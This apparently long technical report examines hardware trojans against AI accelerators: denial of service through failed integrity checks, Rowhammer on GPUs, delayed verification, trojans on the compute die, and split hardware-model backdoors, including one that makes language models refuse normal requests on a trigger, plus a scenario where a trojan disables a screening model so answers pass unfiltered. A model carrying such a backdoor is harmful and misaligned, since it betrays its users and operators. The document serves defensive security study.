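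NeuroPlug hides a network's structure, and Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that Securator, another of their designs, prevents tampering and replay. NeuroPlug would offer less protection against a trojan aimed at an open-weight model, because that model's structure is public. The accelerator still needs the layers in order, so the trojan might count bins instead of reads and corrupt the bin that contains its target weight. It would have trouble making a specific change, because it would have to find the weight inside 60 kilobytes of compressed data, and one wrong bit can garble much of what follows when the accelerator decompresses it.

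Research on these leaks has focused on theft. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a survey of attacks on accelerators, treats attackers who target off-chip memory separately from those who insert hardware trojans, but an attacker who puts a trojan in the memory belongs in both groups. Mohammadi and colleagues call for accelerators to hide or randomize their off-chip access patterns, yet none of the nine types of defence in their summary addresses that leak. They also describe transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as largely unexplored. The evidence on access patterns therefore comes mainly from image classifiers on small accelerators. Nobody has measured how regular a large language model's traffic looks to a circuit in a GPU's memory.

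Even if sound integrity tags prevent a trojan from making chosen changes to the weights, a visible access pattern would let it choose when to make the integrity check fail, for example just before the end of a long computation.

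## Denial of service and late detection when an integrity check fails

Encryption hides data from a trojan and integrity tags reveal changes, but neither can make compromised memory return the data. A trojan in a memory chip can ignore a read command. The memory controller samples the wires a fixed number of clock cycles after it sends the command, so if the chip doesn't respond, the controller reads meaningless values and the tag doesn't match. The check therefore can't distinguish withheld data from corrupted data, and a strict check halts execution in both cases. A trojan in the memory controller can also delay requests, which slows the model without causing any check to fail.

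A strict integrity check also makes an accelerator easier to stop. A few random bit flips seldom do much harm to an 8-bit model, but a single flip is enough to stop an accelerator that halts at the first bad tag.

### A processor that locks itself

The original SGX responded to a failed check by locking the memory controller, which stopped the whole processor until someone turned it off and on again. SGX's designers assumed that only an attacker with physical access could corrupt protected memory. *SGX-Bomb* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) showed that software could too. The attack program ran inside an enclave, a region of memory that SGX protects from all other software. It used Rowhammer to flip a bit in its own protected memory, then read the memory back, which failed the check and locked the processor.

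On a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR4 memory, the quickest lock took 283 seconds. The researchers then refreshed the memory less often to imitate more vulnerable memory. The quickest lock took 30 seconds at half the normal refresh rate and one second at about an eighth. The locked machine did not respond to its keyboard or network. The reset button had no direct effect, and the machine restarted only because the motherboard cut the power after about five seconds.

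The attack needs much less precision than an attack on weights, because flipping any bit in up to 128 megabytes of memory is enough. The consequences for a cloud provider can also last much longer than the restart. Jang and colleagues note that some popular caching services need more than an hour to warm up. Amazon gave customers credits if monthly uptime fell below 99.95%, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

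Intel told the researchers that the cause was vulnerable DRAM. That is a fair response in the case of Rowhammer, since better memory would prevent the bit flips, but it doesn't help when the attacker built the memory.

Intel's current server processors respond less drastically. When a check fails in the integrity mode of their memory encryption, they return a fixed pattern of data and mark it as poisoned, according to Intel (2026). The consequences depend on what reads the data. *KVM: unmap guest memory using poisoned pages*, a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, describes them for TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines. If the processor core can continue, it reports a machine check, a hardware error that the operating system can handle. Otherwise, the core shuts down.

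Intel intended integrity failures to affect only TDX, not the host system, but a flaw in the first few generations of hardware can let the damage spread further, as Huang (2023) explains in *x86/cpu*, a change to the Linux kernel. A write that covers only part of a protected memory line silently poisons the line, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The error appears only when something reads the line, which may be much later.

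### Uncorrectable errors on a workstation GPU

*GPUThor* used a stronger form of Rowhammer on an RTX A6000, a current workstation GPU, with error correction switched on. The GPU's error-correcting code appears to protect each 16 bytes with 8 check bits, so it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Hammering one memory bank for a day caused an average of 23.5 errors that the GPU couldn't repair, or about one an hour. Each of these errors ended every program on the GPU, which then needed a reset.

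The resulting downtime depends on the average running time before an error, T, and the recovery time, R:

share of time lost = R / (T + R)

The researchers take R to be 0.3 hours, the average recovery time for GPU machines in an earlier study of data centres. T is 24 / 23.5, or 1.02 hours, so the GPU is out of service 22.7% of the time, about 5.5 hours a day. They also cite recovery times of up to 20 minutes, which would raise the downtime to 24.6%, or 5.9 hours a day.

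| Running time before an error | Time lost with an 18-minute recovery | Time lost with a 20-minute recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61 minutes (A6000, measured) | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| 20 minutes (A5000, the researchers' estimate) | 47.4% | 50% |
| 1 second (a trojan that acts after every restart) | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured, but it shows the main difference between the two attackers. A Rowhammer attacker has to wait for the right bits to flip, while a trojan can corrupt a block at any time.

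This attack defeats an error-correcting code, which contains no secret and can fail when three bits flip. In one case the GPU miscorrected a triple flip by flipping a fourth bit, and the program continued with wrong data. A 64-bit cryptographic tag would almost certainly have caught that. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a GPU does after it detects an error, but it provides little evidence about how well tags detect errors.

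It also doesn't apply to every GPU. The researchers caused no bit flips on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that they tested. NVIDIA's server GPUs since the A100 can confine many memory errors to the program that encounters them, so other programs continue. Confining errors limits the damage to other customers, but a trojan can still stop its target.

### When the check finishes after the calculation

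*GPUThor* found that programs on an A6000 GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected an uncorrectable error, and could use the corrupted data during that time. On a system without the usual restrictions on the GPU's access to main memory, the researchers corrupted a table that controls access to memory, then used the delay to take control of the host computer. They did this in less than a millisecond and kept control after the GPU had shut down.

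The accelerator in the running example reads all 8 gigabytes of weights in 1.25 milliseconds, so it could generate eight tokens in the ten milliseconds before it stopped. Any delay in detecting the error adds to this, and that delay depends on how much data one tag covers. The table uses the same accelerator and assumes 32 layers of equal size.

| What the check covers | Time needed to read it all | What the accelerator may have done by then |
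| --- | --- | --- |
| One 64-byte block | Practically none | Nothing, if it waits for the check |
| One layer | 39 microseconds | Calculated most of the layer's output |
| The whole model | 1.25 milliseconds | Produced one token |
| All passes for a 500-token answer | 0.63 seconds | Produced the whole answer |

Designers accept late checks because waiting for each check slows the processor. *TensorTEE* (2024), which proposes memory protection for training language models, simulated a neural-network processor that had to verify each 4-kilobyte piece of data before using it. The processor ran 13% slower because decrypted data had to wait for the rest of its piece. *TensorTEE* instead uses one tag for a whole tensor (an array of weights or results) and lets the calculation run while the processor computes the tag, which reduced the slowdown to 2.5%.

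To contain the damage, *TensorTEE* attaches a "poison" bit to each tensor that the processor hasn't verified and to any result calculated from it. An instruction called a verification barrier keeps data inside the processor and its memory until the relevant bits are clear. The processor checks program code before running it, but *TensorTEE* tolerates temporary tampering with other data on the grounds that a pure accelerator has no operating system or access to files, so the corrupted data couldn't be used to steal anything.

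That reasoning overlooks a leak that *PoisonIvy* (Lehman, Hilton and Lee, 2016) closes in general-purpose processors. A processor that calculates with unverified data may use the result as a memory address, which is visible on the bus before the check fails. An attacker can exploit this to extract secrets. *PoisonIvy* therefore blocks memory requests whose addresses might depend on unverified data, as well as writes. With these restrictions, memory protection slowed programs by 1.8% on average and the most memory-intensive ones by 20%.

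In a simple neural network, the memory addresses don't depend on the data, so they reveal little about it. But mixture-of-experts language models calculate which part of their weights to use for each token. A trojan that altered the weights that control this choice could influence which addresses the accelerator requested, and perhaps learn something about the user's input. *TensorTEE*'s barrier doesn't cover this case, because the addresses leave the processor during the calculation.

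Corrupted results can also get valid tags when a check finishes late. Suppose the accelerator uses an altered weight to calculate some keys and values for the language model's cache. It encrypts and tags them like any other results and writes them to memory, so they pass every later check. If the check on the weights then fails, the accelerator has to stop the current calculation. It also has to either discard everything it has calculated from those weights or keep a record, like *TensorTEE*'s poison bits, of which results to discard.

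The safest rule is to release no output until every check it depends on has passed. For a chatbot, that means holding each token until the accelerator has verified all the weights and cached data used to produce it. The delay can be small. Xuan and colleagues offer the option of a single tag for a whole model, which gives a result only when inference ends, but the output isn't ready before then either. If the accelerator computes the tag as fast as it reads the data, only a final comparison remains, which takes a few clock cycles in *TensorTEE*'s design.

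The delay is larger if the checks run in the background and fall behind, or if the system verifies only complete answers. In the example above, verifying only complete answers would make a user wait 0.63 seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer instead of 1.25 milliseconds. Few chatbot users would mind, but a robot that needs a new command every few milliseconds couldn't wait that long, so the system would have to check each command separately.

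### Stopping the system at a chosen moment

A trojan that stopped its accelerator every few minutes would soon attract attention. One that stays inactive until a particular moment can do more harm with fewer failures, and it can use traffic patterns to recognize that moment.

Training a large model is an obvious target. Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state, at regular intervals so that if the job fails, only the work since the last save is lost. Suppose they save one every hour and recovery takes 18 minutes. If failures occur at random, on average once per hour of running time, the job has a 37% chance of running for an hour without one, and an hour's work takes about 2.2 hours on average. If a trojan instead causes a failure 59 minutes after each restart, the failure rate is almost the same, but the job never reaches the next checkpoint.

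The developers could defeat a trojan that relies on a simple timer by saving checkpoints more often or at irregular times. However, each save reads the whole training state out of memory, and a trojan might detect the resulting burst of traffic. One affected accelerator could also stall thousands of others, because they usually have to exchange results before any of them can continue.

An attacker might also disable many machines at once. Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017), in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, warn that attackers could hide Rowhammer programs inside SGX enclaves and use them for coordinated denial-of-service attacks in the cloud. Trojans in one production batch could have a similar effect if they all responded to the same trigger. Spare machines from that batch would then fail along with the ones they were meant to replace.

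Repeated failures give the operator evidence about the cause, but a single failure at an important moment leaves almost nothing to compare. If a model accounts for 1% of a machine's running time and all three failed checks on that machine occurred while the model was running, the odds of that happening by chance are one in a million. If the failures continue when the model is moved to another machine, that suggests a problem with the model or its software, or the same trojan in both machines.

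The error-correcting code may provide another clue. Altered data that passes the code but fails its cryptographic tag is more likely to have been tampered with, because a random word passes a code with 7 check bits only 1 time in 128. A careful trojan's designer could avoid leaving this clue by flipping two bits in a word without adjusting the check bits, so that the operator sees what looks like an ordinary uncorrectable error.

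The error records have gaps. *GPUThor* suggests that administrators watch for sudden rises in corrected errors, but found that NVIDIA's counter for them becomes unreliable after a few thousand. If a processor locks when an integrity check fails, as it did with the original SGX, no software can run to record which address failed.

### What to do after a failed check

A good response to an accidental error may be a poor response to a trojan, because the trojan is still there afterwards.

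| Response | What it can fix | What a persistent trojan can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt and restart | Nothing in the hardware, but it prevents use of the bad data | Stop the machine again after each restart |
| Read the data again | Errors in transit | Corrupt the second read too, or return it intact and cause only a delay |
| Reload from a trusted copy | Damage to stored data | Corrupt the new copy |
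| Retire the affected memory | Faults in one row or chip | Corrupt other rows until the spares run out |
| Move the job to another machine | Faults in the first machine | Stop the job again if the second machine has the same trojan |

Lehman and colleagues argue that halting is the only safe response, because a failed check indicates a physical attack. Their design also has no way to undo calculations based on bad data. An accelerator that checks each block before using it can discard a bad block and read it again, without contaminating any calculations. One that checks later would first have to return to a point at which it had verified everything.

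Each reread also gives a trojan another chance to guess a tag, so the accelerator should limit the number of failures it tolerates. A thousand failures would hardly matter with 64-bit tags, but the tags in Intel's integrity mode are only 28 or 29 bits long (Intel gives both figures). With 28 bits, the chance of a forgery within 1,000 attempts would be about 1 in 268,000. A trojan making one attempt per second would need about eight and a half years on average to succeed, and success would only make the processor accept random data, because this mode uses XTS encryption.

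Retiring memory can help the attacker. On the A6000, each uncorrectable error makes the GPU replace the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has only eight spares. After a ninth error in one bank, the GPU reports that it can't replace any more rows, which qualifies it for return to NVIDIA as defective. *GPUThor* reached that point within 18 hours. A trojan could do it with nine corrupted reads and eight resets. If the trojan is in the memory controller, the replaced rows were never faulty. Some newer Blackwell GPUs can replace an entire memory channel, which would remove a trojan confined to that channel's chips, but not one that handles traffic for all channels.

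If one or two rereads fail, moving the job to another machine is usually the best response, especially if that machine has memory from a different manufacturer. The operator should also keep the old machine for examination instead of resetting it and returning it to service.

Jang and colleagues suggest gentler policies for SGX, such as disabling only SGX after a failure so that ordinary programs can continue. With more complex hardware, the processor could remove just the enclave responsible. Both policies would help a cloud provider with many customers, but not an accelerator that runs a single model, because it has no other work to continue.

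### Whether a visible stop is a success

Processor makers usually take responsibility for confidentiality and integrity but leave availability to others. Intel's security specification for virtual machines under TDX excludes denial of service because the host controls the machine's resources and can always withhold them. The same reasoning applies to a memory trojan, which can stop an accelerator whether or not the memory is encrypted. When Google (2023) reviewed TDX to inform its own deployment, however, it looked for both temporary and permanent denial of service.

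Stopping the model when an integrity check fails is a good outcome if the only concern is altered weights. The trojan was meant to let an attacker control the model's answers, but with the check in place it can only shut the model down. The shutdown also alerts the operator, whereas altered weights might go unnoticed for months. A strict check is less beneficial against Rowhammer. SGX-Bomb shows how such a check turned one harmless bit flip into a failure of the whole machine. A trojan could have caused that failure without the check by corrupting everything it handled.

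That argument is sound for a chatbot or a system that sorts documents, where an outage wastes time and money. It is much weaker where people's safety depends on the next output. Xuan and colleagues intend their design for uses including autonomous vehicles and healthcare. If a vision system halts while a car is moving at speed, it gives no wrong answers, but another system still has to bring the car safely to the side of the road. That system shouldn't depend on the same memory.

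Halting a model when an integrity check fails can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a company uses a second model to screen the first one's answers for dangerous content, and its software sends answers out unscreened whenever the screening model fails to respond. A trojan that recognised the screening model and made its integrity checks fail would disable the screening without changing any weights. The company could prevent this by holding back answers until the screening model recovers, but the attacker could then use the same failures to shut down the whole service.

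## Trojans located where the weights are already decrypted

Encryption and integrity tags protect a weight only until the accelerator decrypts it. The arithmetic units can't multiply ciphertext, so every weight becomes plaintext somewhere on the compute die. A trojan beyond that point can read and replace the weight, and the accelerator won't check it again.

### Following one weight onto the die

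Take the weight of 3 from the counter-mode example. Its plaintext byte is 00000011, its keystream byte is 10110101, and the memory holds the ciphertext byte 10110110. The accelerator reads it in four steps:

1. An arithmetic unit requests the weight. If no on-chip cache has a copy, the request goes to the memory controller.
2. The controller opens the right row, and the DRAM returns the 64-byte block that contains 10110110, along with the block's tag.
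3. The accelerator checks the tag, and the cipher engine XORs the byte with its keystream, which gives 00000011.
4. The die copies the byte into a cache and then a register, and the arithmetic unit multiplies its input by 3.

The weight becomes plaintext in step 3, so what a trojan in the memory controller can do depends on which side of the controller the cipher engine is on.

| Place | Cipher engine between controller and arithmetic units | Cipher engine between memory and controller |
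| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory chip and bus | 10110110 | 10110110 |
| Memory controller | 10110110 | 00000011 |
| On-chip cache | 00000011 | 00000011 |
| Arithmetic unit | 00000011 | 00000011 |

In the first arrangement, a trojan in the controller has no advantage over one on the memory bus, and the tags expose any bit it flips.

In the second arrangement, the trojan can change the weight after the accelerator has checked it. It also handles the weights on their way into memory, so while the operator is loading the model, it could change 3 to −125 before the cipher engine encrypts the byte. The accelerator would then compute a valid tag for −125, and every later check would pass even if the trojan never acted again. Hu and colleagues' controller trojan would also work again, because it could read the pixels it needs to recognise its trigger image.

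On real chips, the boundary between plaintext and ciphertext can fall inside the memory controller. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, notes that server processors with encrypted memory have their AES engine in the on-die memory controller. A trojan in the part of such a controller that drives the memory wires would handle ciphertext, while one in the part that receives requests from the cores would handle plaintext.

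In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the company that supplied the controller. If the controller's design includes the cipher engine, that company could weaken the cipher, much as Swierczynski and colleagues did in a USB drive. An accelerator designer who treats the controller as hostile therefore has to build the cipher engine as a separate block and keep the keys there.

In the custom HBM4E that TrendForce describes, the controller moves into the memory stack. A cipher engine built into the controller would move there too, with its keys, which would defeat the purpose of the engine.

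A designer could also put the cipher engine closer to the arithmetic units, so that even the caches held ciphertext, but this would need much more hardware. At the 6.4 terabytes a second assumed earlier, the accelerator has to process 400 billion 16-byte blocks a second, which takes about 270 AES engines if each finishes one block per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz. Caches let the arithmetic units fetch the same data repeatedly without going back to memory. If the units fetched each weight from the cache ten times, the accelerator would need about 2,700 engines, and the weights would still be plaintext inside the arithmetic units.

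### Thirty weights replaced on their way in

Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated a trojan on the plaintext side. They put it into the Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx that customers build into their own products. The accelerator ran a network that recognises traffic signs. When a certain pattern covered 6.25% of the image, the network classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. It still correctly classified images without the pattern.

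The trojan replaced 30 of the network's parameters as they streamed into the accelerator. That was 0.069% of the total, so the network had only about 43,500 parameters. The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and didn't slow it down.

The usual checks all examine the model before the trojan changes it. A hash of the model file matches because the file is intact. A backdoor scanner finds nothing because the stored weights don't contain a backdoor. Encrypted memory with integrity tags would also fail, because the accelerator would verify and decrypt the correct values of the 30 weights before the trojan replaced them.

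A secret memory layout wouldn't help either, because the trojan finds the weights by comparing incoming data with a stored list, not by address.

An operator might still detect the trojan from the model's raw scores. Once armed, the trojan replaces the 30 weights every time the target model runs, whether or not the pattern is in the image. The classifications stay correct, but the raw scores probably shift a little. Integer arithmetic should give identical results on any correct hardware, so the operator could run the same quantized model on another manufacturer's chip and compare the scores. Floating-point models are harder to compare because rounding can differ between chips.

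The attacker needs access twice. Before or during manufacture, someone has to add the programmable circuit. Once the product is in use, someone has to extract the model, work out the replacement values and load them into the trojan. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest this could happen during a routine inspection, through a break-in or remote access, or by infiltrating the company that supplies the model. The attacker doesn't need the training data. The attacker could also put the dormant circuit in every car and arm it in only a few.

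The second step is the main practical obstacle. Retraining the model may also change the data the trojan searches for, and the attacker would then need access again. Warnecke and colleagues consider the whole attack realistic for nation states and multinational corporations.

It isn't clear how well the result carries over to large language models. If a backdoor in the 8-gigabyte model also required changing 0.069% of the weights, the trojan would have to store 5.5 million replacements, far too many for a small hidden circuit. But the bit-flip attacks on models of that size needed only a handful of changes. A trojan on the plaintext side could easily store those, along with whatever it needed to recognise the right data.

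### Backdoors split between the model and the chip

Two later attacks divide the work between an altered model and a trojan in the accelerator. Neither part does much by itself.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack of this kind on image classifiers. The attacker slightly alters the weights that affect up to three neurons. On trustworthy hardware, the altered model still classifies images correctly, including those with the attacker's trigger. On the compromised accelerator, a trojan monitors the intermediate results of those neurons and, when it detects the trigger, changes the final scores so that the model picks the attacker's class. The attack succeeded every time on three standard image collections and almost every time on ImageNet. The trojan added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

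*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. Changing a final score is enough to change an image's class, but a language model has to write a whole answer that fits the prompt. In this version, the altered weights contain the behaviour the attacker wants, and the trojan activates it by changing intermediate results inside the network. One such behaviour was refusing requests that the model would normally answer.

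The researchers tested three language models on three tasks. When the trigger was in the prompt, the attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time. It also worked when the model produced the trigger in its own answer, with success rates of up to 99.9% on the refusal tasks. An operator who screens only the prompts would miss triggers that appear in the model's answers.

| Attack | Where the trojan acts | What changes in the stored model | Access the attacker needs | Reported hardware overhead |
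| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs, Warnecke and colleagues (2024) | Weights entering the accelerator | Nothing | Chip design or manufacture, then the product in use | 0.24% more circuitry |
| HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues (2025) | Intermediate results and final scores | Weights affecting up to three neurons | Model weights, and chip design or manufacture | As low as 0.01% of area and power |
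| Language models, Amgain and colleagues (2026) | Intermediate results | Weights that detect the trigger and produce the response | Model weights and the accelerator's design | "Negligible" |

Protected memory doesn't stop either of the split attacks. The attacker alters the model before the accelerator loads it, so the accelerator encrypts and tags the altered weights as though they were correct. The trojan then changes intermediate results on the die, where there is no tag to check.

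The altered weights leave evidence in the stored model. If the owner gave the supplier a clean model, comparing the returned file with the original would reveal the changes. However, the supplier has to adapt the model to the chip, for example by quantizing it, so the file would differ from the original anyway. The owner would have to repeat the conversion independently to tell the two kinds of change apart. If the owner downloaded a model that someone had already altered, the owner has no clean original to compare it with.

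Comparing raw scores, as suggested above, would also work less well here. The trojan changes nothing until the trigger appears, so test inputs without the trigger give the right scores. An operator would have to rerun a sample of real requests on other hardware. If the operator reran a random 1% of requests, about 69 requests containing the trigger would have to arrive for an even chance that at least one was rerun.

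The claim that these trojans are hard to detect has less experimental support than the success rates. For HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues argued that testing the chip's logic or power use would be impractical, and they ran no such tests. In the 2026 work, they ran tools that look for trojans in a chip's design code, which did not detect the trojan, but they did not include physical tests of a finished chip.

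Both attacks target small accelerators built for one customer's model, where a single supplier might handle the weights and the chip. The HAMLOCK work explicitly excludes commercial GPUs. A data-centre GPU maker normally doesn't prepare its customers' models, though an attacker could get around this by publishing an altered model and waiting for people to download it. A GPU may also calculate a given neuron's result on a different core each time, which would make it harder for the trojan to find the results it has to monitor.

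### Whether these attacks count against protected memory

Designers of protected memory can reply that these attacks do not contradict their claim, which covers only trojans in the memory. All six designs compared earlier assume a trustworthy accelerator. A trojan on the compute die violates that assumption, so its success does not show whether the protection works against hostile memory.

The critics accept this but think the claim is too narrow to help a buyer much, because the buyer cannot ensure that a trojan is confined to the memory. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a chip's design passes through many companies. The designer, the supplier of a ready-made component, the factory, or someone who intercepts the design files could insert a trojan, and one dishonest party is often enough. An attacker who knows that the memory is encrypted and tagged and can choose where to put the circuit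 will put it on the compute die.

Buyers also have few ways to check the die. A common method is to compare a suspect chip with one known to be free of trojans, but if the designer or a component supplier inserted the trojan, every copy contains it. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit matches its specification, doesn't help if the dishonest party performs it. According to Warnecke and colleagues, the only remaining option is to reverse-engineer the circuit, which is difficult.

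Attestation, the procedure by which a GPU proves its identity to a remote user, doesn't rule out these trojans either. As NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains, each GPU has a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The GPU signs a report on its state, and a remote service compares the report with reference values. This can expose a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware. But a GPU with a trojan inserted during design or manufacture would pass, because it has a genuine key and the correct firmware.

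NVIDIA exaggerates when it tells investors that attestation on its newest platform, Vera Rubin, ensures "the system is tamper-proof". Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) are more careful in the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. They describe attestation as a way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing". The evidence they list concerns the device's identity, firmware and configuration, and none of it comes from inspecting the circuits.

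The critics' argument is strongest when the attacker can reach every part of the supply chain, but many attackers can't. A dishonest engineer at a memory manufacturer has access to memory chips but not to the GPU's compute die, which usually comes from another company. Someone who tampers with memory modules during shipping is limited in the same way. Protected memory stops these people from making changes of their choosing to the weights, so the buyer has to trust fewer companies. It does nothing against a state that controls the factory that makes the compute die.

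The value of that reduction depends on where trojans are most likely to be, and there is little evidence on that. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade reprogrammable chips, but acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of such incidents in AI accelerators. The attacks on the compute die and the memory trojans were all research demonstrations.

### Memory protection in NVIDIA's current GPUs

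On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, even a trojan in the memory has access to plaintext. Chugh explains that NVIDIA leaves the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, likewise report that code and data have to be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works on them. The GPU relies on access control to keep host software and other devices out of a protected region of the memory, and NVIDIA treats the HBM as part of the trusted package. The encryption with integrity tags and replay protection that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe is for data entering or leaving the GPU. They also mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories" without specifying which ones, and they don't mention integrity tags for HBM. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues place probing of on-package HBM outside the threat model. The argument for protected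 memory therefore doesn't apply to the H100's HBM, because its first condition, that the trojan handles only ciphertext, isn't met.

For later GPU generations, NVIDIA's documents don't make clear whether HBM is encrypted. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) doesn't mention integrity tags or freshness for the encrypted external memory of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, so this memory may lack integrity protection, like that of the company's edge computers. The notes don't mention memory encryption for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM. NVIDIA's article on Blackwell security covers attestation and encrypted links between GPUs on the B200 and B300, but not HBM encryption. NVIDIA's product page says that the Rubin platform "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but not how. NVIDIA's description of the Rubin GPU covers the HBM4 memory and its controller in some detail,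 but security only in general terms. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a partner's copy of an NVIDIA article, lists encryption on the links between processors and to other devices, but not on HBM4. The HBM in these GPUs may still be encrypted, but NVIDIA's reason for leaving it unencrypted on the H100, that memory inside the package is hard to probe, applies equally to them. A buyer worried about trojans in HBM would have to ask the company directly.
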